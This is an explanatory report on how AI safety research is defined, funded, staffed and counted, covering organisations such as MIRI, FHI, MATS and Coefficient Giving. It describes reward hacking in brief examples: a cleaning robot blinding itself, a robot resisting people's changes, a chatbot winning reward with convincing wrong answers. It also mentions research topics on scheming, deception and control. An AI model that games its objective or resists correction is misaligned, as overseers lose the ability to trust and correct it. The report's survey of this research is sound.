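# How AI safety research is funded, measured and distributed across countries

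## The field and the organisations in it

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing serious harm. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022) uses the term for technical work that identifies, prevents or limits behaviour a system's designers did not intend. Other writers include research on laws, treaties and company policy, and some would also count much ordinary engineering on the reliability of present-day systems, such as Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) in *AI Safety for Everyone*. The organised field began in the early 2000s with a single American nonprofit. Companies, universities, charities and governments now employ AI safety researchers, and these organisations are funded in quite different ways.

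### What the researchers do

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, called parameters, that an automatic training process adjusts. Anyone with access can look at these numbers but can learn almost nothing from them in raw form. Interpretability researchers build tools that turn them into something a person can understand. The most cited interpretability paper that Toner and Acharya found, by Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus in 2014, introduced a way to see what happens deep inside a network that sorts images. Researchers can use a tool of this kind to check whether a network recognises a car by the car itself or by the road underneath it.

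To train a system, a developer also writes an objective, a rule that scores the system's behaviour, and the training process adjusts the parameters to raise the score. But a system can often satisfy the rule in ways nobody wanted. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the hypothetical example of a cleaning robot that earns reward when it sees no mess, and that could collect the reward by switching off its own vision. Alignment training covers the methods for getting a system to pursue what its designers want. In one widely used method, people read two answers from a chatbot and choose the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers that the second model rates highly. The chatbot's objective therefore comes from human judgements instead of a formula, but a wrong answer that convinces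 the judges can earn as much reward as a right one.

Dangerous-capability evaluation tests what a model can do, rather than how safely it does it. To test hacking ability, for example, evaluators might build a simulated company network, instruct the model to steal a file from it, and record how many steps of the break-in it completes without help. A high score means the model could do damage. Finding out whether it would, and whether the developer's safeguards would stop it, requires separate tests. Many evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that lets people compare AI systems.

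Robustness research studies systems that generally work well but fail in particular circumstances. Toner and Acharya give the example of an image-recognition system that mistakes a stop sign with a few small stickers on it for a speed limit sign.

Governance researchers study what governments and companies should do about the risks of AI, using methods closer to political science than to programming. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, ask how likely it is that countries would hold back each other's AI projects by threatening to sabotage them, and what would make such a standoff more stable.

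### How the field grew

MIRI is the oldest organisation in the field. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, originally to speed up progress towards AI smarter than humans. By MIRI's account, Yudkowsky realised within about three years that somebody would have to align such a system with human values, and most of the institute's research turned to that problem. It took the name MIRI in 2013.

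The other early centre was the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded at Oxford University in 2005. Its focus shifted to AI gradually. Sandberg, one of its longest-serving members, recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) that the ethics of human enhancement took up much of the first few years. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on risks to humanity's survival, and its chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014). FHI took on two technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012.

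According to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), these two institutes did almost all AI safety work in 2014. That holds only under its definition, which covers organisations explicitly trying to reduce the risk that superintelligent machines pose to human survival. Machine learning researchers without that aim were already publishing on related problems. Toner and Acharya describe a group that showed in 2014 that changes too small for a person to notice could make an image classifier label a school bus an ostrich.

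AI safety research began receiving large grants in 2015. In January the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit in Boston, published an open letter calling for research on how to keep AI beneficial, and Elon Musk pledged $10 million in response. Kumar (2015) reports in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* that in July FLI chose 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants and planned to give them about $7 million over up to three years. The money was to come from Musk and from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. Some teams set out to have AI systems learn people's preferences by observing their behaviour, but the projects extended well beyond computer science, and one concerned human control over AI-driven weapons.

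Those grants also show why dates matter in funding figures. A commitment is money that a funder has promised, often for several years, not money paid out in a given year. AI Impacts assumed that the FLI teams spent none of their grants in 2015, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later. A chart of commitments would put the whole sum in 2015, when, on that assumption, the teams spent nothing.

Researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in June 2016. None of them listed MIRI or FHI as an employer. The paper argues that accidents in machine learning systems can be discussed productively without bringing in superintelligence. It sorts accidents by where the design process goes wrong, using a cleaning robot as the example for each kind. A designer may write the wrong objective, so that the robot knocks over a vase because that is the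 faster way to clean (a negative side effect) or blinds itself to collect reward (reward hacking). A designer may know the right objective but be unable to check it often enough. For example, the robot should throw out a candy wrapper and keep a stray phone, but it cannot ask the owner every time (scalable oversight). The objective may also be right but the learning may go badly, as when the robot tries a wet mop on an electrical outlet (unsafe exploration) or applies habits learned in an office to a factory floor (distributional shift).

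These are research problems rather than just bugs because the obvious fixes fail. If the designer penalises the robot for any change to the room, the vase survives, but the robot now has a reason to resist changes that people make. The designer could instead penalise only differences from how the room would look if the robot had done nothing. That is better, but "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot halfway through carrying a heavy box.

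*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) presents this agenda as the source of work on alignment, interpretability and AI control (limiting the harm a model can do). That history is too simple, because Zeiler and Fergus published their interpretability paper in 2014, two years before the agenda. The 2016 list did give people in ordinary machine learning jobs problems they could start on, and it is still in use. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares three of its problems with a real case each and examines what the original definitions miss.

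Company safety teams date from about the same time and were tiny. Staff are usually counted in full-time equivalents (FTEs). One FTE is one person's full-time work for a year, so two people who each spend half their time on safety count as one. AI Impacts estimated that at the end of 2016 DeepMind had three or four FTEs on technical safety, and OpenAI and Google Brain had between 0.5 and 1.5. These estimates rest on anecdotal information about hiring. Some of the growth came from several key researchers leaving MIRI, FLI and FHI for the companies.

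FHI gave governance research its own team in 2017, under Allan Dafoe. The team grew into the institute's largest group and left Oxford in 2021 to become the independent Centre for the Governance of AI.

Governments were the last to enter the field, and in November 2023 the United Kingdom and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes, government-backed bodies that test advanced AI or fund research on its risks. Their names vary, and the British one is now called the AI Security Institute. According to *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), most of the early institutes planned to do technical research themselves and fund work elsewhere. The British institute, for example, has explored safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

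### How money reaches the people who do the work

Much of what these organisations produce is a public good, at least once published, because one person can use it without leaving less for others and people cannot easily be excluded from using it. A company can learn from a paper how to stop a system from gaming its reward without having paid for the research, and others can still use the same findings. The money therefore has to come from someone with a reason to pay other than selling the result.

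Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, fund their own safety research from sales and investors' money, so their safety teams don't need to apply for grants. Managers assign the staff and the large amounts of computing power that experiments on large models need, and can withdraw both. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems more intelligent than people, and promised it 20% of the computing resources the company then had. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in less than a year and, citing unnamed people familiar with its work, that the team never got the computing power. OpenAI set up a smaller "mission alignment" team in 2024 and has since dissolved it, moving its seven members elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

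Google DeepMind's team, which works on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most mental work, has been steadier. In *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024) list subteams for interpretability and scalable oversight, alongside a Frontier Safety group. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) write that the team now puts more of its effort into getting its work into production. That helps make Google's own products safer, but its benefit to others depends on what the company publishes.

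Outside funders therefore have a reason to find out what research companies will do unprompted. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) tries to predict this, partly to help governments and philanthropists decide what to support. Funders would also need to consider which institution suits the work. The paper's example is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reconstruct a network's inner workings piece by piece, which may suit universities.

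University groups draw on the widest mix of sources, and the money usually passes through the university's administration before a researcher can spend it. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) got its first funding from the entrepreneur James Martin, through an interdisciplinary school he had endowed at Oxford. An insurance company, private donors, the European Research Council and FLI followed, and Open Philanthropy later became the most important funder. Sandberg reports that a large part of Open Philanthropy's 2018 grant stayed unspent because the Faculty of Philosophy had little administrative capacity for hiring and then froze hiring. He also mentions a joke unit of labour, "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing the 308 emails it took to get one small grant into FHI's account after the funder and the university had both approved it. This is the institute's side, and Sandberg warns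 that his account is not unbiased. The faculty let the remaining contracts lapse, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024. Its closing statement lists AI companies, government agencies, nonprofits and specialised academic centres as the places where researchers now work on its old topics.

Nonprofits avoid that layer because their funding comes mainly from grants and donations, which go to the organisation directly. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) includes several in its list of safety groups, among them Redwood Research and Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR), which tests what advanced models can do. Some nonprofits also pass money on to other organisations, so adding up every organisation's income can count the same money twice. For example, Musk and Open Philanthropy gave to FLI, which in turn funded a research centre at FHI. AI Impacts counted that money once, under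 FHI.

Governments fund AI safety institutes, which spend part of the money on their own staff and part on grants. A university researcher may therefore apply to an institute for funding much as she would to a foundation. *Math for AI safety* (2026), which invites mathematicians to join the field, lists the British institute among the grantmakers they might approach, alongside private ones such as Coefficient Giving.

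Training fellowships pay people at the start of their careers, usually with philanthropic money, and pair them with an experienced mentor for a first research project. The best known, ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), began as a side project of some students connected with Stanford. Coefficient Giving first funded the programme in 2019, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). The first cohort had five fellows, and the programme had no permanent full-time staff. MATS now runs several cohorts a year, of around 100 fellows each, and admits between 4% and 7% of applicants. It reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security, some of them at the largest AI companies and in government institutes. Coefficient Giving, which repeats this figure, has a stake in the programme's success, and its chief executive discloses that his wife works at MATS. Even if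 accurate, the figure does not show how many of these alumni, selected from a large pool of applicants, would have entered the field without the fellowship.

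## What counts as AI safety research, and how large the field is

AI safety has no central journal, and the main research repositories have no category for it. Researchers who measure the field have to decide what counts as AI safety and then classify tens of thousands of papers, usually with a machine learning model. Estimates of AI safety's share of AI research range from about 2% to 8%, largely because researchers define the field differently and search different sources. Headcounts of the field also depend on these choices.

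### Three counts of papers

The largest count comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project at Georgetown University that tracks research trends. ETO defines AI safety research as research focused on making sure that AI systems "effectively perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" in real use. The definition is deliberately broad because people use the term in many different ways. Analysts first labelled a sample of articles by hand. ETO then put together simple rules, based on keywords and other clues, and kept a rule only if at least 74% of the articles it selected were about safety. It used these rules to roughly label a larger set of articles, then trained a classifier on those labels. ETO ran the classifier on the English-language AI articles in its corpus, which holds over 280 million scholarly articles in all, according to its *Documentation*.

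Two counts from 2026 cover only peer-reviewed papers accepted by major conferences, where computer scientists publish much of their work. One covers the machine learning conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) adds a general AI conference, three on language processing and three on ethics and society. Both counts use language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to sort papers by title and abstract into four classes: safety, ethics, reliability and explainability, and everything else. Silva's safety class covers work on "aligning, interpreting, or securing highly capable systems" against misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. The wording follows frontier developers' published safety frameworks, and the three-conference count uses nearly the same class. Silva adds a second stage, in which a model rates how central safety is to each candidate paper. This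 stage removed 990 of 3,172 papers in which safety was a side note.

| Count | Safety includes | Papers covered | Classifier | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* | Bias, explainability, robustness and alignment | English-language AI articles, 2018–2023 | Model trained to imitate analysts' judgements | About 45,000 articles, about 2% of AI research |
| Three-conference count | Risks from advanced AI and misalignment | 55,794 papers at ICLR and ICML (2019–2026) and NeurIPS (2019–2025) | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 2,328 papers (4.2%), from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026 |
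| Silva | Risks from advanced AI and misalignment | 69,290 papers at ten conferences, 2020–2025 | Two DeepSeek V4.1 Flash models, in two stages | 2,182 papers (3.1%), from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025 |

The two conference counts for 2025 are very close, at 6.1% and 6.4%, but they are hardly independent. Both use DeepSeek models to sort the same kind of text into almost the same classes. Most of the papers are also the same, since ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS supply 12,319 of Silva's 20,160 papers for 2025, or 61%. The agreement suggests that the method gives stable results when different researchers use it, but a mistake that DeepSeek models tend to make would appear in both counts.

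Silva looked for such mistakes by having a model from another family, Gemma 4, relabel samples of the papers. The two models agreed 98% of the time on whether a paper belonged in the study. They agreed 85% of the time on whether its concern with safety or ethics was central enough to count, giving a Cohen's kappa of 0.46. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, so 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement, but it tends to be low when one answer is much more common, as here. One of the paper's authors reviewed 34 disagreements on this point and sided with the original model in 29. The broad trend probably holds, but the exact number of safety papers depends on a judgement on which the two models often differ.

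ETO's 2% is not directly comparable with these figures. It covers articles only up to 2023, when safety made up just 1.5% of papers in both conference counts. It is also a share of a much larger total. If 45,000 articles are about 2%, the total is over two million, and most of those never appeared at a leading conference. The broadest definition can therefore produce the smallest percentage. The 8.3% for 2026 is about four times ETO's 2%, but an unknown part of that difference comes from the change of method.

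Sorting the same papers under two definitions is a better test of how much the definition matters. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* had classified papers from many of the same conferences, using a broader definition of safety that includes robustness, uncertainty and verification. Silva found 4,317 of those papers in the new corpus and compared the labels. Of the 1,882 that *Mind the Gap!* classified as safety research, only 27.3% fell into Silva's safety class. Another 31.0% went to reliability and 32.1% to general machine learning, where words such as "safe" can have a purely technical meaning. The two projects also used different classifiers, which may explain some of the gap. The classifiers probably don't explain most of it, because the projects agreed on 81.1% of the ethics papers.

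The definition also affects how fast the field appears to grow. Both conference counts jump between 2023 and 2024, from 1.5% to 4.2% in one and to 4.0% in the other. Under Silva's rules, a paper on tricking an image classifier is reliability research, while a paper on tricking a chatbot is safety research. Many researchers who studied such attacks switched to chatbots once chatbots became common. Their new papers would have counted as safety research even if they had no new interest in catastrophic risk. It is unclear how much of the jump this explains.

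### Four hard cases

The counts differ on fairness audits, such as a test of whether a company's hiring software rejects qualified applicants of one race more often than others. ETO would normally count this audit as safety research because it assumes, unless there is evidence otherwise, that developers do not intend their systems to do things most people condemn, such as discriminating illegally. A biased system has therefore failed at its intended function. Both conference counts would put the audit under ethics. Silva makes an exception for social bias in language models when a paper treats it mainly as a safety problem, for example in a test of a chatbot's safeguards.

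ETO also counts a paper on making image classifiers robust to noise or deliberate tampering as safety research, while Silva classifies it as reliability research. It is less clear how the three-conference count would classify such a paper, because it has a class for reliability but also lists adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs designed to make a system fail) as a safety topic. Adversarial robustness was its largest safety topic in 2020–2022, before chatbots were in wide use, so the count probably included some papers on image classifiers.

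Methods that make a chatbot more helpful are the hardest to classify. The usual one, training on human preferences, is both a standard form of alignment training and a way for companies to improve their products. ETO excludes general gains in accuracy but includes alignment with human intentions, and helpfulness could be either. Silva requires safety to be at least an equal goal of the paper, but the classifier uses only the title and abstract. If two groups published the same algorithm, one as a way to align models and the other as a way to get better answers, perhaps only one of the papers would count.

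None of the three counts includes unpublished company studies. ETO covers only public research. The conference counts cover only accepted papers, so they also miss the preprints, workshop papers, company reports and blog posts in which much safety research first appears. A company with a large safety team can therefore account for very little of the research counted.

ETO's definition is broader than the narrow one, but it also excludes some work that the narrow one includes. Its rules ordinarily leave out research agendas, so *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 paper that set out many of the field's problems, would probably not count. Public policy papers are also less likely to qualify, because most of them are about incentives for developers rather than the systems themselves, whereas Silva's safety class includes policy and governance.

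### What the papers are about

Each safety paper in both conference counts is also assigned a main topic. The table lists the largest topics and a few small ones that matter to the public case for the field. Red-teaming means attacking a model to find out what makes it misbehave, safeguards are protections such as filters that block harmful use, and agent foundations is the mathematical theory of systems that pursue goals.

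| Topic | Three-conference count, 2019–2026 | Silva, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 (28%) | 761 (35%) |
| Alignment training | 457 (20%) | 398 (18%) |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 (13%) | 127 (6%) |
| Red-teaming | 286 (12%) | 422 (19%) |
| Safeguards | 199 (9%) | 124 (6%) |
| Scalable oversight | 164 (7%) | 113 (5%) |
| Dangerous-capability evaluation | 55 (2%) | 11 (0.5%) |
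| Scheming and deception | 34 (1%) | 14 (0.6%) |
| Agent foundations | 27 (1%) | 37 (2%) |
| Control | 9 (0.4%) | 2 (0.1%) |
| Biological risk | 3 (0.1%) | 1 (under 0.1%) |

Adversarial robustness and red-teaming together make up 25% of safety papers in both counts, but the counts divide that share differently between the two topics. Both topics involve attacks on models, and the classifiers seem to have separated them in different ways. The figures for small categories are therefore even less reliable than the totals.

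Silva notes that control, scheming, dangerous-capability evaluation and biological risk make up only 28 papers, or 1.3%, although these are the dangers people usually cite to argue for the field. The share is still only 4.3%, or 101 papers, in the three-conference count. Neither count includes company documents or reports from AI safety institutes, where dangerous-capability evaluations often appear. An interpretability researcher may well also be motivated by the risk of deception without mentioning it in the abstract.

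Interpretability is the largest topic partly because Silva counts any interpretability paper that gives general insight into how models represent things or reason, even in toy models. A study of how a tiny network learns to add numbers could qualify without mentioning any danger. So the "narrow" definition, which excludes most work on bias and image classifiers, still includes a lot of basic science.

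In Silva's data, interpretability and related work on understanding models fell from 55.9% of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025, as research on attacking and constraining language models grew. Agent foundations fell from 17.6% to 0.6%, though the number of papers on it changed little, from about six to about eight. The total number of safety papers at these conferences grew from 34 to 1,282 over the same period.

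### Counting people

A headcount can include researchers who publish little. One from September 2025 estimates about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in technical AI safety and about 500 in non-technical work, such as policy and advocacy. The same author estimated 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTEs for 2022.

The 2025 estimate lists organisations with an estimated number of FTEs for each. Its author searched for organisations with Google and an AI research tool, looked through their websites, LinkedIn pages and publications, and then made what he calls an intuitive guess at each one's FTEs. The technical list has about 70 entries, including Anthropic with 40 FTEs, Google DeepMind with 30 and OpenAI with 15. This method can't support a total more precise than about 600 active technical FTEs. Different versions of the post give 604 or 620, and one of them lists the same nonprofit twice.

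The author fitted an exponential curve to the technical figures for 2010 to 2025 and got annual growth of 21% in FTEs and 24% in organisations. But going from 300 FTEs to 600 in three years takes growth of 26% a year. The curve gives a lower rate partly because it includes the slow years before 2020. The author also assumed that every organisation has had its present staff since the year it started, so Google DeepMind is counted as having 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it was founded. The author accepts that this makes the early figures too high. That lowers the estimated growth rate.

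Comparing the two estimates directly has a different problem, because the 2025 list includes organisations that the 2022 estimate missed. The technical organisations on the list that already existed in 2022 had roughly 400 FTEs in 2025, 100 more than the 2022 estimate. Growth from 400 would be only about 15% a year, but that assumes these organisations had as many staff in 2022 as in 2025. The true rate for technical staff could be above or below 21%. The problem is worse for non-technical work. A rise from 100 to 500 would mean growth of 71% a year, but organisations that existed by 2022 account for nearly 300 of the 500, so as much as half of the apparent rise could come from the longer list.

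The total is probably too low for technical research. It mostly covers people at organisations known for AI safety, and leaves out several Chinese groups and many academics who do similar work under another label or split their time. A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI pointed out that the list showed 10 technical FTEs for the center when the true figure was nearer 18. The three-conference count also suggests that the total is too low, since only 150 of the 954 safety papers from 2026 with available text had a confirmed link to a tracked safety organisation or funder.

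Overcounting is more likely on the non-technical side. The list gives 25 FTEs to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, an institute that works on many questions about AI, and one of its staff thought perhaps a quarter of that work was relevant. The list also includes campaigners and grantmakers, who are part of the field but do not necessarily do research.

Counting authors gives a far larger number. *Mind the Gap!* found 9,634 people whose papers at the conferences it covered between 2020 and 2025 matched safety keywords and no ethics keywords. Only 1,233 of them had written two or more such papers. Neither figure measures full-time work, and both use the wider definition of safety. Still, they suggest that many people contribute to safety research occasionally and far fewer do it for a living.

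There is no complete public headcount for 2026 yet. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research* (2026) describes an attempt that spring to find every AI safety organisation and estimate its staff and spending for the fellowship programme MATS. It leaves the results for MATS to publish, probably later in the year. Olson's Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026), gives a rough estimate for AI companies alone, reportedly 373 safety staff, or 3.4% of the workforce.

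That is far more than the 85 technical FTEs listed for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI together in 2025. Hiring may explain some of the difference, but probably not most of it. OpenAI reportedly has about 200 safety staff, compared with 25 technical and governance FTEs on the 2025 list. A company's safety staff can include people who moderate content or write usage policies, and Olson's column has no common definition separating them from researchers. The size of the field could also change quickly. According to an April 2026 review of hiring, 2,000 to 2,500 people are expected to finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026, about twice the 2025 headcount, although it is unclear how many of them will find jobs in the field.

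### Whether safety and ethics should be separate

AI ethics studies the harm that AI systems do to people and groups, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and decisions that nobody has to answer for. Much of the gap between the broad and narrow counts of safety research depends on whether they include this work. The safety label can also affect which problems get tests, staff and money.

One reason to separate research on extinction risk from research on harms such as discrimination is that extinction would be worse. Silva, who rejects this view, quotes two people who hold it. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argued in 2023 that all other issues stop mattering once humanity is extinct. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said he considered machines replacing people a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. If extinction is likely enough, this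 is a good argument for spending more on preventing it, but it does not show that discrimination falls outside AI safety. Aviation safety includes preventing turbulence injuries, even though plane crashes are worse.

A more practical reason is that the two groups use different methods, and specialists with different tools might reasonably work in different places. Safety researchers tend to look for a fault in the system's objective or training, which they can try to fix. Ethics researchers more often trace harm to the institutions that built and used the system, and the remedy may be a law or a say for the people affected. *Mind the Gap!* reports a complaint from engineers that calls for justice or inclusion are hard to turn into changes to a model. There is also a case for separate categories in measurement, which Silva accepts. If every gain in reliability counted as safety, a company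 could present ordinary product improvement as progress against catastrophic risk.

Critics of the separation reply that attention and money are limited, and that speculative dangers draw both away from people whom AI systems are already harming. Paper counts can partly test this claim. Between 2020 and 2025, ethics papers in Silva's corpus rose from 318 to 1,213 and stayed at roughly 5% to 7% of the total, while safety papers rose from almost none to slightly more than ethics papers. Ethics research therefore grew in absolute terms alongside safety, but it might have grown faster if safety had not, and its share at the machine learning and language conferences fell to 4.2%. Paper counts are also weak evidence of politicians' attention, which is part of the critics' concern.

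Silva argues that the boundary determines whose harm counts as a catastrophe. Most frontier developers' frameworks set thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but not for a model that systematically disadvantages Black users in housing or employment. NVIDIA and Cohere are exceptions. In the research, 11.3% of safety abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 77.8% of ethics abstracts. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none names Black communities.

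Silva acknowledges that some of this follows from the definition. If a classifier assigns most papers on bias to ethics, few of the remaining safety papers will mention race. Silva therefore also checked which terms abstracts in every class use for racial harm. Of 254 papers that focus on race, three describe the harm in safety terms. This check avoids the circularity, but it is mostly evidence about the language researchers use. Research on racial harm exists, and "bias" may be a good name for what it studies. It is unclear whether safety researchers and developers read it.

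*Mind the Gap!* maps who writes papers with whom in AI safety and AI ethics, and reports that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one community. Chains of at most five co-authorship links connect 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when the same network's community labels are assigned at random. The separation is real, but "schism", the paper's word for it, seems too strong, because 51% of authors with at least two papers had used both vocabularies and belonged to neither camp. The paper also emphasizes that 1% of authors sit on 58.0% of the shortest routes between the communities. With random labels the figure is still 52.9%, so this mostly reflects how co-authorship works in general.

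The same paper argues that the two communities share problems as well as people. For example, interpretability researchers and people whose loan applications were rejected by a model both want to know why it produced that output. Tools from one community could help the other audit systems, and methods for involving the public could help alignment researchers decide whose values a system should follow. The communities could work together on particular problems without merging, keeping their own definitions and being open about their disagreements, though this takes patience and will not always be possible.

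Judging from Silva's evidence, the most convincing case for closer contact is the harm that safety measures cause. Several papers in the corpus found that filters for toxic language, and in one case alignment training, worked worse for speakers of African American English or otherwise harmed racialised users. The papers framed these findings as ethics. A filter that blocks harmless messages because of the writer's dialect is also a faulty safeguard, so the people who build safeguards need to know about such findings wherever they are published.

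## Philanthropic funding

Most philanthropic money for AI safety passes through one grantmaker, Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its main donors are Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, who give through a foundation called Good Ventures. A handful of other funders each give tens of millions of dollars a year. The AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic have also produced charitable fortunes far larger than what the field has spent, but very little of that money has reached AI safety research so far.

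### Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving funds technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, which means training and other support that brings people into the field. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to this work in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. These figures exclude its biosecurity grants.

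Only part of this money pays for research. Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team gave $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025, according to the chief executive's annual letter. If the larger totals include all of those grants, technical safety made up 27% of the money in 2024 and 45% in 2025.

People outside the organisation had estimated much smaller sums by adding up the grants in its public database. One count found about $46 million for AI safety in 2023. But the database is incomplete. Coefficient Giving's main AI fund listed 184 grants for 2025, while the technical safety team says it alone made more than 200 that year. By the summer of 2026, the fund listed only 46 grants for the year. Larger grants could explain some of that drop, but many grants probably appear late or not at all.

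The outside count also used a narrower definition, covering work on risks from advanced AI, such as human extinction, while a grant for security or training can be listed under another heading in the database. Multi-year grants also make the yearly figures fluctuate. For example, a five-year, $11 million grant to a Berkeley research centre counts entirely towards 2021.

Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant to date is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving. That is more than its technical safety team gave in total in 2025. Resolution plans to have AI systems do part of the work of alignment theory, the mathematical side of alignment research. It argues that these systems can now make real progress on theory, and that theorists have better ways to check an answer, such as going through a proof line by line, than experimenters trying to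 raise a score. Resolution also thinks superintelligence could arrive within a few years, so it wants to work at closer to the speed of the AI companies.

Resolution gets $108 million of the $160 million as a base, and the other $52 million depends on how well its hiring goes and how much computing power it needs. Resolution will also pass a small part of the base on to other researchers. Adding the full $160 million to a total for 2026 could therefore include money that Resolution never receives and count the money it passes on twice.

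Two other large grants from 2026 run over several years. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to limit the harm an untrustworthy model can do, is due to receive more than $70 million over two years, or about $35 million a year. Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI, is due to receive $68 million over three years, or about $23 million a year. Its grant is more than double what Coefficient Giving gave it in the previous four years. If the 2026 total includes all three grants, they make up about 30% of it, but the organisations will spend much of the money in later years. Epoch's work on benchmarks and economics would fall outside a narrow definition of safety research.

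### The other grantmakers

The figures below are the latest for the other large funders. They mix plans, commitments and donations made on a funder's advice, so they give only a rough idea of size.

| Funder | Latest figure | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Longview Philanthropy | $177 million in the first half of 2026; over $60 million in 2025 | Donations it directed towards reducing risks from AI |
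| Macroscopic | Up to $100 million planned for 2026 | AI safety, and possibly its other causes, such as animal welfare |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $20–40 million planned for 2026 | Mostly reducing the risk that AI poses to human survival |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million for its first AI safety programme | Academic research on the science of AI safety |
| Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) | About $6 million a year historically | Small grants, perhaps two-thirds of the money for AI safety |
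| OpenAI Foundation | Over $130 million in grants being finalised in 2026 | "AI resilience", which includes model safety and three other areas |

Longview mainly advises wealthy donors, so much of the money attributed to it belongs to other people. The $177 million is the increase in the running total on its website, from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026. One very large donor could account for that increase, so doubling the figure to estimate the full year would be risky.

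The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In recent years it has typically made about 100 grants a year, many of them not for research. Tallinn's priorities include speed limits for AI development, liability laws and off-switches. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, funds work on misuse, cooperation between advanced AI systems and the welfare of AI systems. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and his wife Wendy fund Schmidt Sciences. Most of its AI money goes to beneficial uses of AI and to faster progress in the technology, and a small part goes to its safety programme.

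LTFF is the smallest funder in the table, but it has mattered a lot to people without an employer. Its median AI safety grant was about $25,000, compared with about $257,000 at Open Philanthropy, and it would pay one person to study or work alone for a few months. Its staff are all part-time, equivalent to about one full-time employee, and it has published no grant report since early 2024. In April 2026 it announced it was looking for new leadership, and applicants may have to wait longer for money during the search. So a large new institute may have found it easier to raise money in 2026 than an unknown researcher who needed $25,000.

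Funders also give money to one another. About 40% of LTFF's income in 2022 came from Open Philanthropy. Lightcone Commons, a new fund, planned to give around $20 million in its first round, with money from Tallinn, Moskovitz, LTFF and others. If a grantee is funded by Lightcone Commons, SFF and Coefficient Giving, all of that money might come from only two fortunes.

### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, held interests in the company worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). In March 2026 the Foundation's chair, Bret Taylor, promised it would give at least $1 billion over the following year.

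The OpenAI Foundation's $1 billion pledge covers all of its programmes, though some coverage presented it as money for AI safety, including Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) describes the plan as funding for life sciences and health, along with work on how AI affects jobs, the economy and mental health. In October 2025, the Foundation had already promised $25 billion for similar causes, without saying when it would spend the money.

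Little of the nonprofit's grant money so far has clearly gone to safety research. In 2024 it gave away $7.6 million. Observer reports that this included two safety grants totaling $1.95 million: $950,000 to the University of California, Berkeley, for research on controlling systems more intelligent than people, and $1 million to an AI safety fund at the Meridian Institute. Four AI companies and several philanthropists set up that fund in late 2023 with over $10 million, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

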